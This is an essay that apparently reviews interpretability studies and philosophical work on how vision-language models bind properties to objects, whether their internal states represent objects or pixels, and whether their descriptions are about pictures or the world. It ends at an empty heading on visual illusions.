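If both twin dogs are in the same photograph, the camera links the photograph to both of them. To describe the dog on the left as asleep and the dog on the right as awake, a model has to keep track of which properties go together. This is a version of what psychologists and neuroscientists call the binding problem.

Language models face the same problem with text. Given "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", a model has to connect Alice with Paris and Bob with Tokyo. Paperno describes evidence that models do this with abstract identifiers, which are vectors that link a name to a city but don't represent either the name or the city. When researchers swap the identifiers, the model answers as if Alice were in Tokyo.

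In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) looked for something similar in models that process images. They asked whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it, and then changed the case in two ways. In a location swap, the objects exchange places and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the picture stays the same but they ask, for example, where the blue square is relative to the red circle instead of the reverse. Either change reverses the correct answer, so a model that always answers "left" gets only one answer in each pair right.

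Accuracy on single questions hid many failures. With photographs, one version of LLaVA-1.6 answered 89 percent of single questions correctly, but it got both answers right in only 78 percent of location-swap pairs. Some of the underlying language models scored 50 percent on written descriptions of simple scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but they got no pairs right.

To see how models represent position, the researchers studied LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, which have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. They used drawings of coloured shapes placed on a grid. For each mention of an object in the question, such as "red circle", they took the activation $h$ and subtracted the average activation for all red circles. This removes what red circles have in common and leaves, among other things, information about where this one is. They then averaged the remainders $\bar{h}$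 for all objects with the same position $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{ID}_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bar{h} \mid \text{position} = \pi\,\right]$$

The result for "left" is a vector that doesn't depend on which shape is on the left. If the red circle is on the left, the researchers can make its activation resemble that of a circle on the right:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\mathrm{ID}_{\text{right}} - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}})$$

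They made the opposite change to the words "blue square" and left the picture and the question unchanged. Paperno reports the results of this steering experiment. The table shows how often, at the most effective layer, the model gave the answer that would have been right if the shapes had swapped places.

| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
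| Written description of the scene | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Written description, language model alone | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

The researchers also tried vectors computed from shuffled position labels and vectors for the wrong axis (up and down instead of left and right). Like the random vectors, these had much weaker effects. This is good evidence that the models use the position vectors to answer the question, at least in these simple scenes.

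The researchers also found a direction for an object's role in the question, meaning whether the question asks where the object is or uses it as a landmark. Disrupting this direction made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it helped the models answer both questions in a role-reversal pair. Paperno treats an object's position as a property of the referent and its role as part of the description. One reason to agree with him is that an object's position changes when the scene changes, while its role changes when only the question does.

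### Markers for the objects that matter

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question before the image, so that it could affect how the models processed the visual tokens. (The two Songs are different people.) They wanted to know whether an object's visual tokens carry a sign that the question concerns it. They used Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, with three kinds of task:

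- Counting, such as "How many shapes are red?"
- Yes or no questions, such as "Is there a circle?"
- Spatial questions, such as "What shape is above the green square?"

The researchers called an object a referent if it matched the question. They trained probes on 1,000 images per task to separate referents from other objects. The probes performed at chance in the early layers and best in the middle to late layers. When the researchers replaced the question with an empty prompt or a caption that listed the objects, the probes stayed at chance in every layer, so mentioning an object wasn't enough to mark it as a referent.

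They tested whether the models used this information by comparing an object's activations when it was a referent with its activations when it wasn't. The average difference gave them a vector. If a picture had one green shape and the question was "How many green shapes are there?", they could add the vector to a blue cross to try to get the answer "2", or subtract it from the green shape to try to get "0". For spatial questions, they subtracted the vector from the correct object and added it to the one on the opposite side.

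With Qwen2.5-VL, these changes produced the intended answer in about 60 percent of counting cases and nearly all cases on the other two tasks. The tests included only questions the model had answered correctly before the changes. Random vectors did worse, though strong enough ones could turn "1" into "0" or "yes" into "no", presumably because they damaged the information about the object. The researchers therefore kept the steering below the strength at which random vectors began to have this effect.

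Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, except that the spatial vectors transferred poorly to counting. The vectors also worked on 100 photographs. In one example, the researchers asked for the objects to the left of a bottle and moved the marker to an object on the other side, and the model's answer was "Wine glass". Models therefore seem to use the same kind of marker for several tasks, although the weaker counting results suggest that they also use something else.

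### An object, a region or a slot?

Song, Lepori and Pavlick call these vectors reference representations, but "reference" here means relevance to the question. "Is there a circle?" isn't about any particular circle, and the circle in the picture counts as a referent only because it fits the description. Several objects can also carry the marker at once, which is how a blue cross can raise the model's count of green shapes to two. Unlike a name for a particular object, the marker normally applies to whatever fits the description.

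The interventions do separate the marker from fit. A model can name the object on the right when asked about the one on the left. This resembles Donnellan's party example, in which a guest asks about "the man drinking a martini" and picks out a man who isn't drinking one. But the guest had that man in mind, whereas the researchers chose the object in the experiment.

The position vectors aren't names either. The vector for "left" is the same for a circle and a square, and if the two shapes exchange places, they exchange vectors. The "left" vector seems to work like the words "on the left". Paperno is right that position is a property of the referent, but a description can mention such properties. The position vectors may therefore show how a model refers by fit, not that it has some other way to refer.

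Psychologists have proposed markers for human vision that are more like demonstratives. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) reviews two theories. In Zenon Pylyshyn's theory, the visual system tracks a few objects with visual indexes, which stay on each object like a finger, without recording its colour or shape. In the theory of Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, the visual system opens an object file for each object and stores its properties there.

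The theories differ on whether these markers have descriptive content, but even a file with content needn't refer to whatever fits that content. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of onlookers who shout "It's a bird; it's a plane; it's Superman!" The word "it" refers to the same thing throughout, even though the description changes. Similarly, if an object passes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, people may still see it as one object. Continuity in space and time can matter more than the properties stored in the file.

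A visual index would stay with Bella when she moved, but a position vector for "left" would not. Still pictures can't show whether models also have markers that follow an object. Researchers could test this better with a video in which the twins cross paths behind the sofa, by checking whether any marker stays with Bella when she comes out on the other side. Peters and Kriegeskorte argued in 2021 that standard feedforward image networks had no representations of this kind. Those networks processed single frames without a language model, so the argument doesn't settle the question for current systems.

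Another suggestion is that the markers refer to slots in the model's working memory. Whether human working memory has slots is itself controversial. Early theories held that visual working memory has a few slots, each holding a whole object, but later experiments found that people can forget an object's features separately. A marker can also help organise records without referring to them. For example, the number on a hospital wristband keeps a patient's test results together, but it refers to the patient.

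It is harder to tell whether the descriptions refer to objects or to regions of the image. In the drawings the shapes exist only on the canvas, so the circle on the left cannot be separated from the region it occupies. Position vectors also appeared when a language model was given written descriptions and no image, which is some evidence against regions. However, Song, Paperno and Gatt computed the vectors separately for images and text, so the vectors may not represent the same thing in both cases.

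Whatever the markers represent, they would be the same for the two photographs of the twins, so a marker can't refer to Bella by itself. At most, it could work like the word "that", which picks out different things on different occasions.

### Which comes first, the object or the description?

A model could decide which object to describe and then find words for it, or the words could come first. Paperno sets out three hypotheses that would all fit the models' behaviour:

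- *Pipeline*: the model settles on a referent, then on a way of describing it, and then on the words, as the older programs did.
- *Form first*: the model produces a likely string of words, and the referent is whatever satisfies them.
- *Joint*: the referent and the description settle together, with no separate stages.

If the form-first hypothesis is right, a model's description would refer to an object solely because the object fits it. Under the pipeline hypothesis, the model would use the description to pick out something it had already selected, which is closer to Donnellan's referential use.

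To test the hypotheses, Paperno proposes showing a model a red circle and a blue square and having it complete "The blue square is to the right of". The red circle stays in the same place, and only a third object changes. "The circle" is enough to identify the red circle unless the third object is a circle of another colour, in which case the model needs to write "the red circle". The test can work only if changing the third object affects which words the model tends to choose.

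Researchers could then find the layer at which a probe can read off the position of the object the model is about to describe. At each layer, they could also decode the activation after "the" directly into words and see when "red" or "circle" becomes more likely. The pipeline hypothesis predicts that the position becomes readable first, while the joint hypothesis predicts that the two develop together. If the choice between "red" and "circle" came first, the description would seem to be guiding which object the model selects.

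Paperno presents this as a plan and reports no results. Even clear support for the pipeline hypothesis would show only that the model selects a place in the scene before it selects words. The model would select the same place in the photograph of Bella as in the photograph of Bonnie.

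## Whether internal states represent objects or patterns of pixels

A dog in an image affects a vision-language model's activations only through the pixel values. If a probe finds a "dog" direction in those activations, why say that the direction represents dogs, as seems natural, and not a pattern of pixels? Philosophers call this the distality problem. "Distal" means out in the world, where the dog is, and "proximal" means at the system's boundary, which for a vision-language model is the pixel array.

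We can also ask which of the dog's properties the state represents, since it might represent the animal as a dog, as a pet or as something furry. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls this the vertical problem and points out that it comes up only once we agree that the state is about the animal.

### Why correlation favours the pixels

With a photograph, the chain of causes runs from the dog $D$ to the pixel array $X$ to the state $S$, and the dog has no other way to affect the state. A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that in such a chain

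$$I(D;S) \le I(X;S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The state contains at least as much information about the pixels as about the dog.

Suppose a camera is pointed at a garden and can produce only four arrays. The table gives invented probabilities for each array when a dog is in the garden and when no dog is there. It also shows which arrays turn the state on.

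| Array | Dog | No dog | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large brown shape | 0.25 | 0 | on |
| Small brown shape | 0.20 | 0.05 | on |
| Dark kennel | 0.05 | 0.15 | off |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 0.30 | off |

The small brown shape is occasionally a fox, and the dog is occasionally out of sight in its kennel, so the state is on 90 percent of the time when the dog is in the garden and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. The state therefore shares 0.53 bits of information with the dog's presence. It shares a full bit with the pixel array, because the array determines whether the state is on. If a state represented whatever it correlated with best, this one would represent pixels rather than the dog.

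The result is different if we compare the dog with one array at a time. Knowing only whether the array is the large brown shape gives 0.31 bits about the state, which is less than the dog gives. The set that contains both brown shapes gives more than the dog does. For a real network, the corresponding set would contain an enormous number of arrays, which might have nothing in common except that they turn the state on. Much of the debate is about whether such a set is a serious candidate for what the state represents.

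The inequality also holds for human vision, with patterns on the retina in place of pixels. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects rather than retinal images. If he is right, a state doesn't always represent what it correlates with best, so the inequality can't show that models represent only pixels.

### What selection adds

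Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because only the pumping helps explain why selection favoured them.

The usual example in this literature is a toad. Certain cells in its midbrain, called T5(2) cells, fire when something small and elongated moves lengthwise across its view, and the toad generally tries to catch whatever it is. In nature this is often a worm, but a strip of cardboard has the same effect. If the cells have the function of responding to worms, their response to cardboard is a mistake. Teleosemantics can therefore answer Fodor's disjunction problem, because worms help explain why toads have these cells and cardboard doesn't. (The philosopher Karen Neander thinks the cells represent only something small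 and elongated moving lengthwise, so that the cardboard is no mistake. That is a dispute about the vertical problem.)

Models didn't evolve, but their internal states may still have functions. Landau and Keren point to Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which functions can also come from learning and design. Training adjusts a vision encoder's parameters to reduce its errors, so a state that tracks dogs may persist because tracking dogs helped reduce them.

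The distality problem returns here. The toad's ancestors detected worms by responding to patterns of light on their retinas, and Neander accepts that if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favoured the system for doing both. An encoder can likewise respond to dogs only by responding to pixels, so its history seems to give its "dog" state the functions of responding to both.

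### Following the information outwards

Neander's solution relies on the direction of information. She holds that the pattern on the toad's retina carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. Her notion of information has to run from effects back to causes, unlike mutual information, which is the same in both directions. When only one of two candidates for content carries information about the other, she chooses the one the information is about, which here is the worm. By the same rule, an encoder's internal state represents the dog rather than the pixels.

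However, the rule may go too far. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads that evolved to snap only at the red ones because toads need potassium. The colour carries information about the potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad's state represents potassium-rich food. But Neander also holds that perception represents surface properties, not hidden ones.

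The same problem could arise for an encoder. Suppose developers train one to sort photographs of dogs by the breed listed on each dog's pedigree papers. A curly coat carries information about a dog's ancestors, so a state that responds to curls might represent a poodle grandparent.

### Constancy

Schulte starts instead from perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a stable property while the input varies. A tennis ball doesn't seem to shrink as it rolls away, although its image on the retina shrinks. The toad's T5(2) cells respond to an object one centimetre high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or 32. Schulte argues that the object is present each time, while no single retinal pattern is. He concludes that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object, not to any particular pattern.

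This excludes single patterns, but not the set of all the patterns that activate the cells. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. "A worm" is less disjunctive than "this pattern, or that pattern, or that one". If several natural causes remain, the state represents the most immediate one, so the toad's state represents the insect's colour and not its potassium.

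In the garden example, Schulte could say that the dog is represented, rather than "large brown shape or small brown shape". The "dog" state of a real encoder also responds to many different arrays of pixels, but this isn't yet evidence of constancy. The encoder may have learned only that each of a thousand textures goes with dogs, without tracking any property of an object as the view changes. Tests of size, shape and colour constancy would be more informative.

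Size is the easiest to work out. In a simple camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $d$ has a height in the picture of

$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

where $f$ depends on the camera. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels, three photographs might compare as follows.

| Photograph | Real height | Distance | Height in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dog, near | 60 cm | 3 m | 200 pixels |
| Large dog, far | 60 cm | 6 m | 100 pixels |
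| Small dog, near | 30 cm | 3 m | 100 pixels |

Researchers could look for a state that varies with size and see how it responds to these three pictures. It should be about the same for the first two if it tracks the dog's real height, and for the last two if it tracks height in the picture. Steering could then show whether the model uses this state to answer "How tall is the dog?"

The pictures would need to include some furniture or floor, because a small dog nearby can otherwise look like a large one further away. A colour test could compare a white dog in the shade with a grey dog in the sun. But many cameras correct for the lighting before they save a file, so the experimenters would have to switch off this correction to find out what the encoder itself does.

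On Schulte's theory, even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether a state represents the object or the pattern of pixels, because content also depends on the state's history. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, imagines a species whose ancestors had a capacity for constancy but always lived in the same light. The same pattern of light then accompanied the object every time, so the pattern is as good a candidate for the content as the object is. An encoder would be in this position if its training set showed every dog from the same distance in the same light. It might still recognize dogs in other conditions, but this ability couldn't explain why training preserved the state.

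### Dretske's alternative

Garson thinks that Schulte restricts an argument of Fred Dretske's to constancy mechanisms for no good reason. Dretske's argument needs only several different inputs that lead to one state. Suppose a kangaroo rat goes into the same internal state whether it sees a rattlesnake or hears one. Because either the sight or the sound can produce the state, it isn't about either one, and the snake is the obvious remaining candidate. Constancy mechanisms are one way that many inputs can lead to one state within a single sense, but the argument works just as well across senses.

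Garson also considers the naturalness rule ad hoc, since it removes disjunctive contents by stipulating that content isn't disjunctive. Dretske relies on learning instead. If the rat can learn a new sign of rattlesnakes, such as their smell, no fixed list of sights and sounds will give the content of its state over time. In Garson's version of the argument, the function of the rat's detection system was always to produce the state in response to whatever signs the rat learns, rather than to a particular list. Garson finds the immediacy rule plausible but thinks it answers a vertical question, since everyone already agrees that the toad's state is about the insect.

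A vision-language model's visual tokens often resemble the vectors it computes for words, so a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" may lead to some of the same states. If they do, those states don't obviously represent either the pixels or the letters.

A counterpart to the rat's learning is harder to find. New kinds of picture can come to activate a state during training, but the parameters normally stay fixed afterwards, so the set of arrays that activate the state stays fixed too. A defender of Dretske could reply, as Garson does for animals, that training never gave the encoder the function of responding to that particular set.

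Dretske admitted that his argument doesn't help with an organism that has only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet. Some states in a network may be like this. Landau and Keren say that early layers can work as edge detectors while later ones respond to parts of objects. A state that responds only to a step in brightness within one patch may represent a pattern of pixels, or nothing determinate, even if a state twenty layers later represents dogs.

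Schulte has replied that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two problems, one empirical and one about response functions that change. The second problem is serious for networks, because each round of training can change what activates a state and may also change what the state has the function of responding to. A theory that relies on learning has to explain why the content stays the same throughout training.

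### A stand-in among the pixels

Balthazar's main objection is that constancy doesn't remove the indeterminacy even when it works. He imagines two surfaces side by side, a white one that reflects all the light falling on it and a grey one that reflects half. When the light has an intensity of 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. If the light drops to 3, they send 3 and 1.5.

A visual system could keep the white surface looking white by following the simple rule that the brightest region is white. But then which region is brightest in the incoming light also stays the same. Every time the system correctly detects white, this relation is present along with the white surface, and it is a single relation rather than a long list of alternative patterns.

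One could still argue that the internal state represents the surface, because a surface's colour seems more natural than a relation between regions of light. Balthazar replies that some relations, such as distance, are as natural as any other property. The causes of colour are often relational too. For example, an electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's orbital and a vacant one.

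This objection extends to any vision encoder. A network computes whatever constancy it has from the array, so some feature of the array always stands in for the object. But that feature isn't always as simple as "the brightest region". Probably no one could describe the feature that stands in for dogs without mentioning either dogs or the network's own parameters. Balthazar's argument is therefore more convincing for colour than for dogs.

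Balthazar also describes a case in which the rule fails. If light of intensity 9 falls on the grey surface and light of intensity 3 falls on the white one, the grey surface sends 4.5 units to the eye and the white one sends 3, so the grey surface looks white. This is an error if the state is about surfaces, but not if it is about which region is brightest. To choose between these interpretations, we need to know what the state is for.

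On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, applies this theory to dragonflies, which have neurons that fire when a small target crosses their view. The motor system uses this signal to steer towards the target. It has succeeded in the past because there was a mosquito in the right place. The light on the dragonfly's eye mattered only because it produced the signal, so it isn't part of what the signal represents.

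In a vision-language model, the language model uses the encoder's output. The language model's success depends on what training rewards, which may be unrelated to physically catching an object.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the vectors of a language model trained only on text could be about the world. The word "grounding" has several meanings, including linking representations to each other and linking them to a body of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the basic kind is referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

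The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding:

1. *Information*: the system's internal states stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world.
2. *Selection*: a history of selection has given the states the function of carrying this information.

Smoke meets the first condition with respect to fire, but not the second, because nothing selected smoke for indicating fires. Without that function, it also can't misrepresent anything.

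In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that taking images as input is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these conditions. Images aren't necessary because text already carries information about the world, through the people who wrote it. The argument that words inherit their reference is similar, but this one is about the states inside the model, so the model also has to meet the selection condition.

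Their preprint uses a thought experiment to explain why images aren't sufficient. Millions of people receive brain implants at birth that record everything they perceive and every movement they make. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It has far richer input than any current model, but its training compares its predictions only with more recordings. The same could be said of a vision encoder that learns by filling in missing parts of images. It needs the right learning history "to represent more than patterns in pixel space", as the blog post puts it.

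Training on prediction may sometimes provide this history. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board, because doing so helps it predict. An encoder trained to fill in missing image patches might similarly do better by tracking dogs, since a visible left ear is good evidence of a right one. The encoder case is less clear than the board game, where the rules fully determine which moves are legal.

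### What caption training rewards

Training on captions seems more promising because the captions are about dogs, but the training formula measures only how well the model's words match the caption. The following examples show how a caption can fail to match the picture or what was in front of the camera.

| What was there | What the picture shows | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| a dog | a dog | "a dog" |
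| an empty sofa | a dog, pasted in later | "a dog" |
| a dog under a blanket | a blanket | "Bella hiding" |
| a jackal | a jackal | "a fox" |

Success in caption training literally means writing what a person would write, so in every row the model does best by producing the caption. For the retouched photograph, the caption matches the picture rather than the room. The caption by Bella's owner matches the room, because the owner knew something the picture doesn't show. If annotators regularly mistake jackals for foxes, the model does best by making the same mistake.

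In teleosemantics, however, what a state represents can also depend on why it helped, not just on the literal training target. A "dog" state made captions easier to predict because people generally write "dog" when they see one. They do this for puppies, greyhounds and dogs in silhouette, without consulting the pixel values. These pictures get the same word because they all show dogs. This is a good reason to think that caption training selects for something beyond patterns of pixels. Training a model to fill in missing patches doesn't support that conclusion as directly.

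But this doesn't settle whether the state represents the dog in the picture or the dog that was in front of the camera. Most training photographs involved both, so both help explain why the state was useful. One could even argue that the state represents "things that people would call dogs", since a state that tracked these would do better in training than one that tracked dogs wherever people make consistent mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all.

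### Frozen models

Shanahan raised a different objection in 2022. Most vision-language models of the time relied on frozen models of how text and images go together. He thought this made the relation between the user's image and the model's words "mere correlation", whereas the relation between the world and people's words about it is causal. If a model says that a picture shows a dog, it may be responding to a kennel, because kennels and dogs often appear in the same pictures.

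Shanahan's kennel example shows that we may be wrong about which part of a picture caused the word "dog". It doesn't show that there is no causal relation, since a dog can cause the pixels and the pixels can cause the word. Researchers can check which part was responsible by removing the dog and leaving the kennel, or the other way round. If the word appears with the kennel but not with the dog, this particular state is a poor dog detector. According to teleosemantics, it might still represent dogs, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful to them than a missed predator.

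Freezing a model also doesn't erase the history of its states. If the toad's T5(2) cells owe their function to evolution, they keep it even in a toad that never learns anything. Shanahan's objection is stronger as an argument about belief, which was his subject. He thinks a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence. He imagines a model that proposes descriptions of an image, checks them (perhaps by asking a person), and learns to avoid false ones. He says talk of belief would be less problematic in that case.

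Fine-tuning on human feedback is a little like this. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people rank them by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training moves the original model towards answers that would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model a function beyond predicting the next word. If raters reward true answers, the internal states that survive training do so partly because they carry information about the world, and a model that gives a false answer fails to do what training selected for.

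Shanahan thinks that fine-tuning changes much less. In his view, the model still produces likely words, but now they are likely words that raters would approve of. This matters for images because a rater normally sees only the picture the model sees. If the picture shows a lifelike toy dog, a rater who takes it for a real one will reward an answer that calls it a dog over one that calls it a toy. Such feedback can correct a model that reports a dog in a picture of a cat, but when the picture itself is misleading, it rewards agreement with the rater, even when the rater is wrong.

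If the raters had been present when the photographs were taken, or knew which ones showed toys, their rankings would depend on facts that the pictures don't show. There would then be better reason to say that states selected using those rankings represent real dogs, even though the model's input would still be pixels. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this kind of difference in training matters more than the type of input the model takes.

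### Training through action

A robot can discover by touch that what looks like a dog is a toy, but connecting a model to a robot isn't enough to change what the model's states represent. In SayCan, a 2022 system that Shanahan discusses, a language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which steps were possible. The language model had learned from text alone, so the robot's successes and failures had not shaped its states.

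Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in vision-language-action models, which process images and text and also produce a robot's movements. They mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models train on images, language, and records of the robot's posture and movements. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, at least some of these models' internal states persist because they help to choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world.

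Training on the results of actions could separate things that caption training treats as the same. Suppose a robot has to pick up a dog's bowl, and a life-size photograph of the bowl lies on the floor beside it. The caption "a bowl" would suit either, but the robot can lift only the real one. If the outcome of the attempt affects training, it favours internal states that distinguish the bowl from the picture. A pattern of pixels wouldn't explain the robot's success, just as the light reaching a dragonfly's eye doesn't explain how it gets fed.

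The strength of the argument depends on how the model is trained. If training only rewards the model for reproducing movements that a person once made with the robot, much as captioning rewards it for reproducing what a person wrote, then the bowl explains the model's success only indirectly, through its role in what the person did. If training also depends on whether the robot ends up holding the bowl, the bowl can explain the model's success directly.

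Even then, the states with the strongest case for representing objects would be those the robot needs for its tasks, such as states that track where the bowl is and how wide to open the gripper. A robot that has only picked up bowls has had no practice with dogs, and a chat assistant that describes a dog on a sofa may have had no training through action.

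## Descriptions of what a picture shows and descriptions of the world

Suppose a vision-language model's internal states represent dogs and not patterns of pixels. When the model writes "There is a dog", the sentence could still be about the room where somebody took the photograph, or only about the scene the photograph shows. It could even be a loose way of talking about marks on a surface, as when someone sorting jigsaw pieces says "There's some dog over here".

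### Truth in a picture

Let $p$ be the picture, and let the operator $\mathrm{In}_p$ mean "in picture $p$". "There is a dog" then has three readings:

- *World*: $\exists x\,\mathrm{Dog}(x)$. A dog was there when the camera took the picture.
- *Scene*: $\mathrm{In}_p\,\exists x\,\mathrm{Dog}(x)$. The picture shows a dog.
- *Surface*: $\exists r\,(\mathrm{Region}(r,p) \land \mathrm{DogMarks}(r))$. Part of the picture's surface has marks of the kind in which people see dogs.

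The operator works like "in the story", and its position affects the meaning. $\mathrm{In}_p\,\exists x\,\mathrm{Dog}(x)$ requires only that the picture show some dog or other, whereas $\exists x\,\mathrm{In}_p\,\mathrm{Dog}(x)$ requires an actual thing that the picture shows as a dog. A photograph of Bella meets both conditions. A painting of an imaginary dog meets only the first.

Pictures also leave many things open. Bella either has a microchip or doesn't, but a photograph of her may not show which. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that a picture can't settle, such as what is inside a closed box. The right answer was "unknown". The questions were selected for their difficulty, and the models got between 11 and 58 percent right. When a photograph shows a real closed box, there is a fact about what is inside, even though the picture doesn't show it.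 But most of the boxes in this test came from image generators, so there were no contents to know about.

Four pictures show how the readings come apart.

| Picture and description | World | Scene | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of Bella: "There is a dog" | true | true | true |
| Painting of a unicorn: "There is a unicorn" | false | true | true |
| Generated photograph: "There is a dog" | no room to check | true | true |
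| Photograph of a wall with a framed photograph of Bella: "There is a dog" | false, unless a dog was also in the room | false, because it shows only a picture of a dog | true |

The surface reading gives the same result every time, because pictures with very different origins can have similar marks. In the last case, the operator applies twice: in the outer picture there is a photograph, and in that photograph there is a dog. If someone crops out the wall and the frame, most people would say the remaining picture simply shows a dog. Light from Bella still helped produce it, although she was in front of an earlier camera.

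### What makes a picture show a dog

The oldest answer is that pictures resemble what they depict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people commonly trace this view to Plato's *Republic*. The painting of the unicorn is a problem for it, because there is no unicorn for the painting to resemble.

Richard Wollheim started instead from what viewers can see in a picture. Someone looking at a painting of a dog sees a dog in it and at the same time notices the painted surface. People can also see faces in clouds, though clouds don't depict faces, so Wollheim added a standard of correctness. For paintings, the maker's intention sets the standard, provided suitable viewers can see the intended thing in the painting. For photographs, what was in front of the camera also matters.

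This account fits generated pictures awkwardly. A user who types "a dog on a sofa" may have no intention about cushions, but the picture may clearly show three. If a model reports three cushions, the report seems true. Some details of what a picture shows must therefore depend on what viewers can see in it, since nobody intended them.

Nelson Goodman pointed out that "a picture of a unicorn" can mean either that the picture stands for a particular unicorn, which is never true, or that it is a certain kind of picture, a unicorn-picture. A picture's kind doesn't have to match what it stands for. A cartoon that portrays the adult Winston Churchill as a baby is a baby-picture that stands for a grown man. Similarly, if a filter makes the elderly Bella look like a puppy, "There is a puppy" is true of the scene shown, though "Bella is a puppy" is false.

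Hyman (2015) complains that philosophers have often confused what he calls the sense and the reference of pictures. He thinks Goodman wrongly treated a theory of depiction as mainly a theory of reference, "as it were, a theory of the portrait". His warning applies to descriptions too. A model that correctly reports a dog in a picture has identified what kind of picture it is, but the picture may not portray any actual dog.

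### Seeing Bella through a photograph

Kendall Walton argued in his 1984 essay "Transparent Pictures" that people literally see things through photographs, much as they do through mirrors and telescopes. Suppose an explorer comes back from the jungle with sketches of a dinosaur. The sketches depend on what the explorer believed was there, so a hallucination could have produced them. Photographs would have shown whatever was in front of the camera, regardless of the explorer's beliefs.

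Edwin Martin objected that seismograph traces, footprints and hopelessly blurred photographs also have mechanical causes, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismograph trace. Walton agreed in his reply, *Looking Again through Photographs*, that the causes of these things are equally mechanical. A mechanical cause therefore can't be enough for transparency.

Walton's 1984 essay considered a machine rather like a vision-language model, which responds to the light from a scene and prints an accurate description. Walton denied that anyone reading the printout would see the scene. People looking at things tend to confuse things that are alike, such as a house and a barn, whereas readers are more likely to confuse "house" with "hearse" than with "barn". If he was right, reading a model's description of Bella isn't a way of seeing her. But the printout could obviously still be about the scene,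 so a description can be about Bella without being transparent.

Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll rejected transparency for photographs as well. They thought that seeing an object requires being able to locate it relative to oneself, and a photograph of Bella doesn't tell a viewer where she is. Walton's counterexample, which Moon defends, is a viewer in a room full of mirrors who sees a flower but may have no idea where it is. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, by Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin, develops the location objection and avoids the counterexample by asking whether the process carries information about location, whatever the viewer believes. Yetter Chappell (2018) denies that seeing has any location requirement, and also rejects Walton's claim that it matters whether beliefs mediate the causal link.

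A model that describes a photograph of Bella would probably fail any test of location, as it would have failed Evans's test for thought about a particular dog. But these are tests for seeing and thinking. A photograph can carry information about the colour of Bella's coat without showing where she is now, and the information about colour is enough to check "The dog is brown" against Bella herself.

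Because of the causal link, a description read as a claim about the world has something to be true or false of, but the user may not want that reading. A blind person who photographs their living room and asks "Is the dog on the sofa?" wants to know about the room, while an art student who uploads a painting and asks the same question wants to know about the scene it depicts.

A generated picture lacks this link. If Bella had been black, her photograph would have shown a black dog, but no dog is related to the generated picture in this way. The photographs used to train the image generator included dogs, but changing the coat of any one of them would have made almost no difference to the picture. The picture depends much more directly on what the user typed, as a commissioned painting depends on the commission. In Goodman's terms, it is a dog-picture that isn't of any dog.

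Some pictures are partly photographic and partly generated. If a user uploads a photograph of Bella and asks a generator to put her on a beach, the coat in the picture may still depend on Bella's coat, but the waves don't depend on any actual sea. "The dog is brown" could be true of Bella, while "The sea is rough" could be true only in the picture. In *Digital Fabrication and its Meanings for Photography and Film*, Crippen (2019) treats computer-generated imagery as a challenge to the idea that films are essentially photographic, but still holds that photography is transparent. These views are compatible because many pictures that look like photographs aren't photographs.

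### Questions about the image itself

Some questions are about the image itself. A user might ask how many pixels wide it is, whether it has compression marks, or what colour value it has at a certain point. A model could answer these correctly without identifying anything in the scene.

Even here, "the image" can mean the user's file or the resized version the model receives. A file might be 4,000 pixels wide, but Gemma 3 works on an array of 896 by 896 pixels and can't determine the file's width from those pixels alone. Resizing can also blur compression marks that are visible in the original.

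A question about colour can have different correct answers for the surface of a picture and the scene it shows. If a white dog is lying in deep shade, the pixels showing it might have red, green and blue values of 110, 112 and 120, which is a mid-grey. "The dog is white" is true of the scene, and "These pixels are grey" is true of the surface. Someone who asks "What colour is this?" could mean either.

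### Visual illusions

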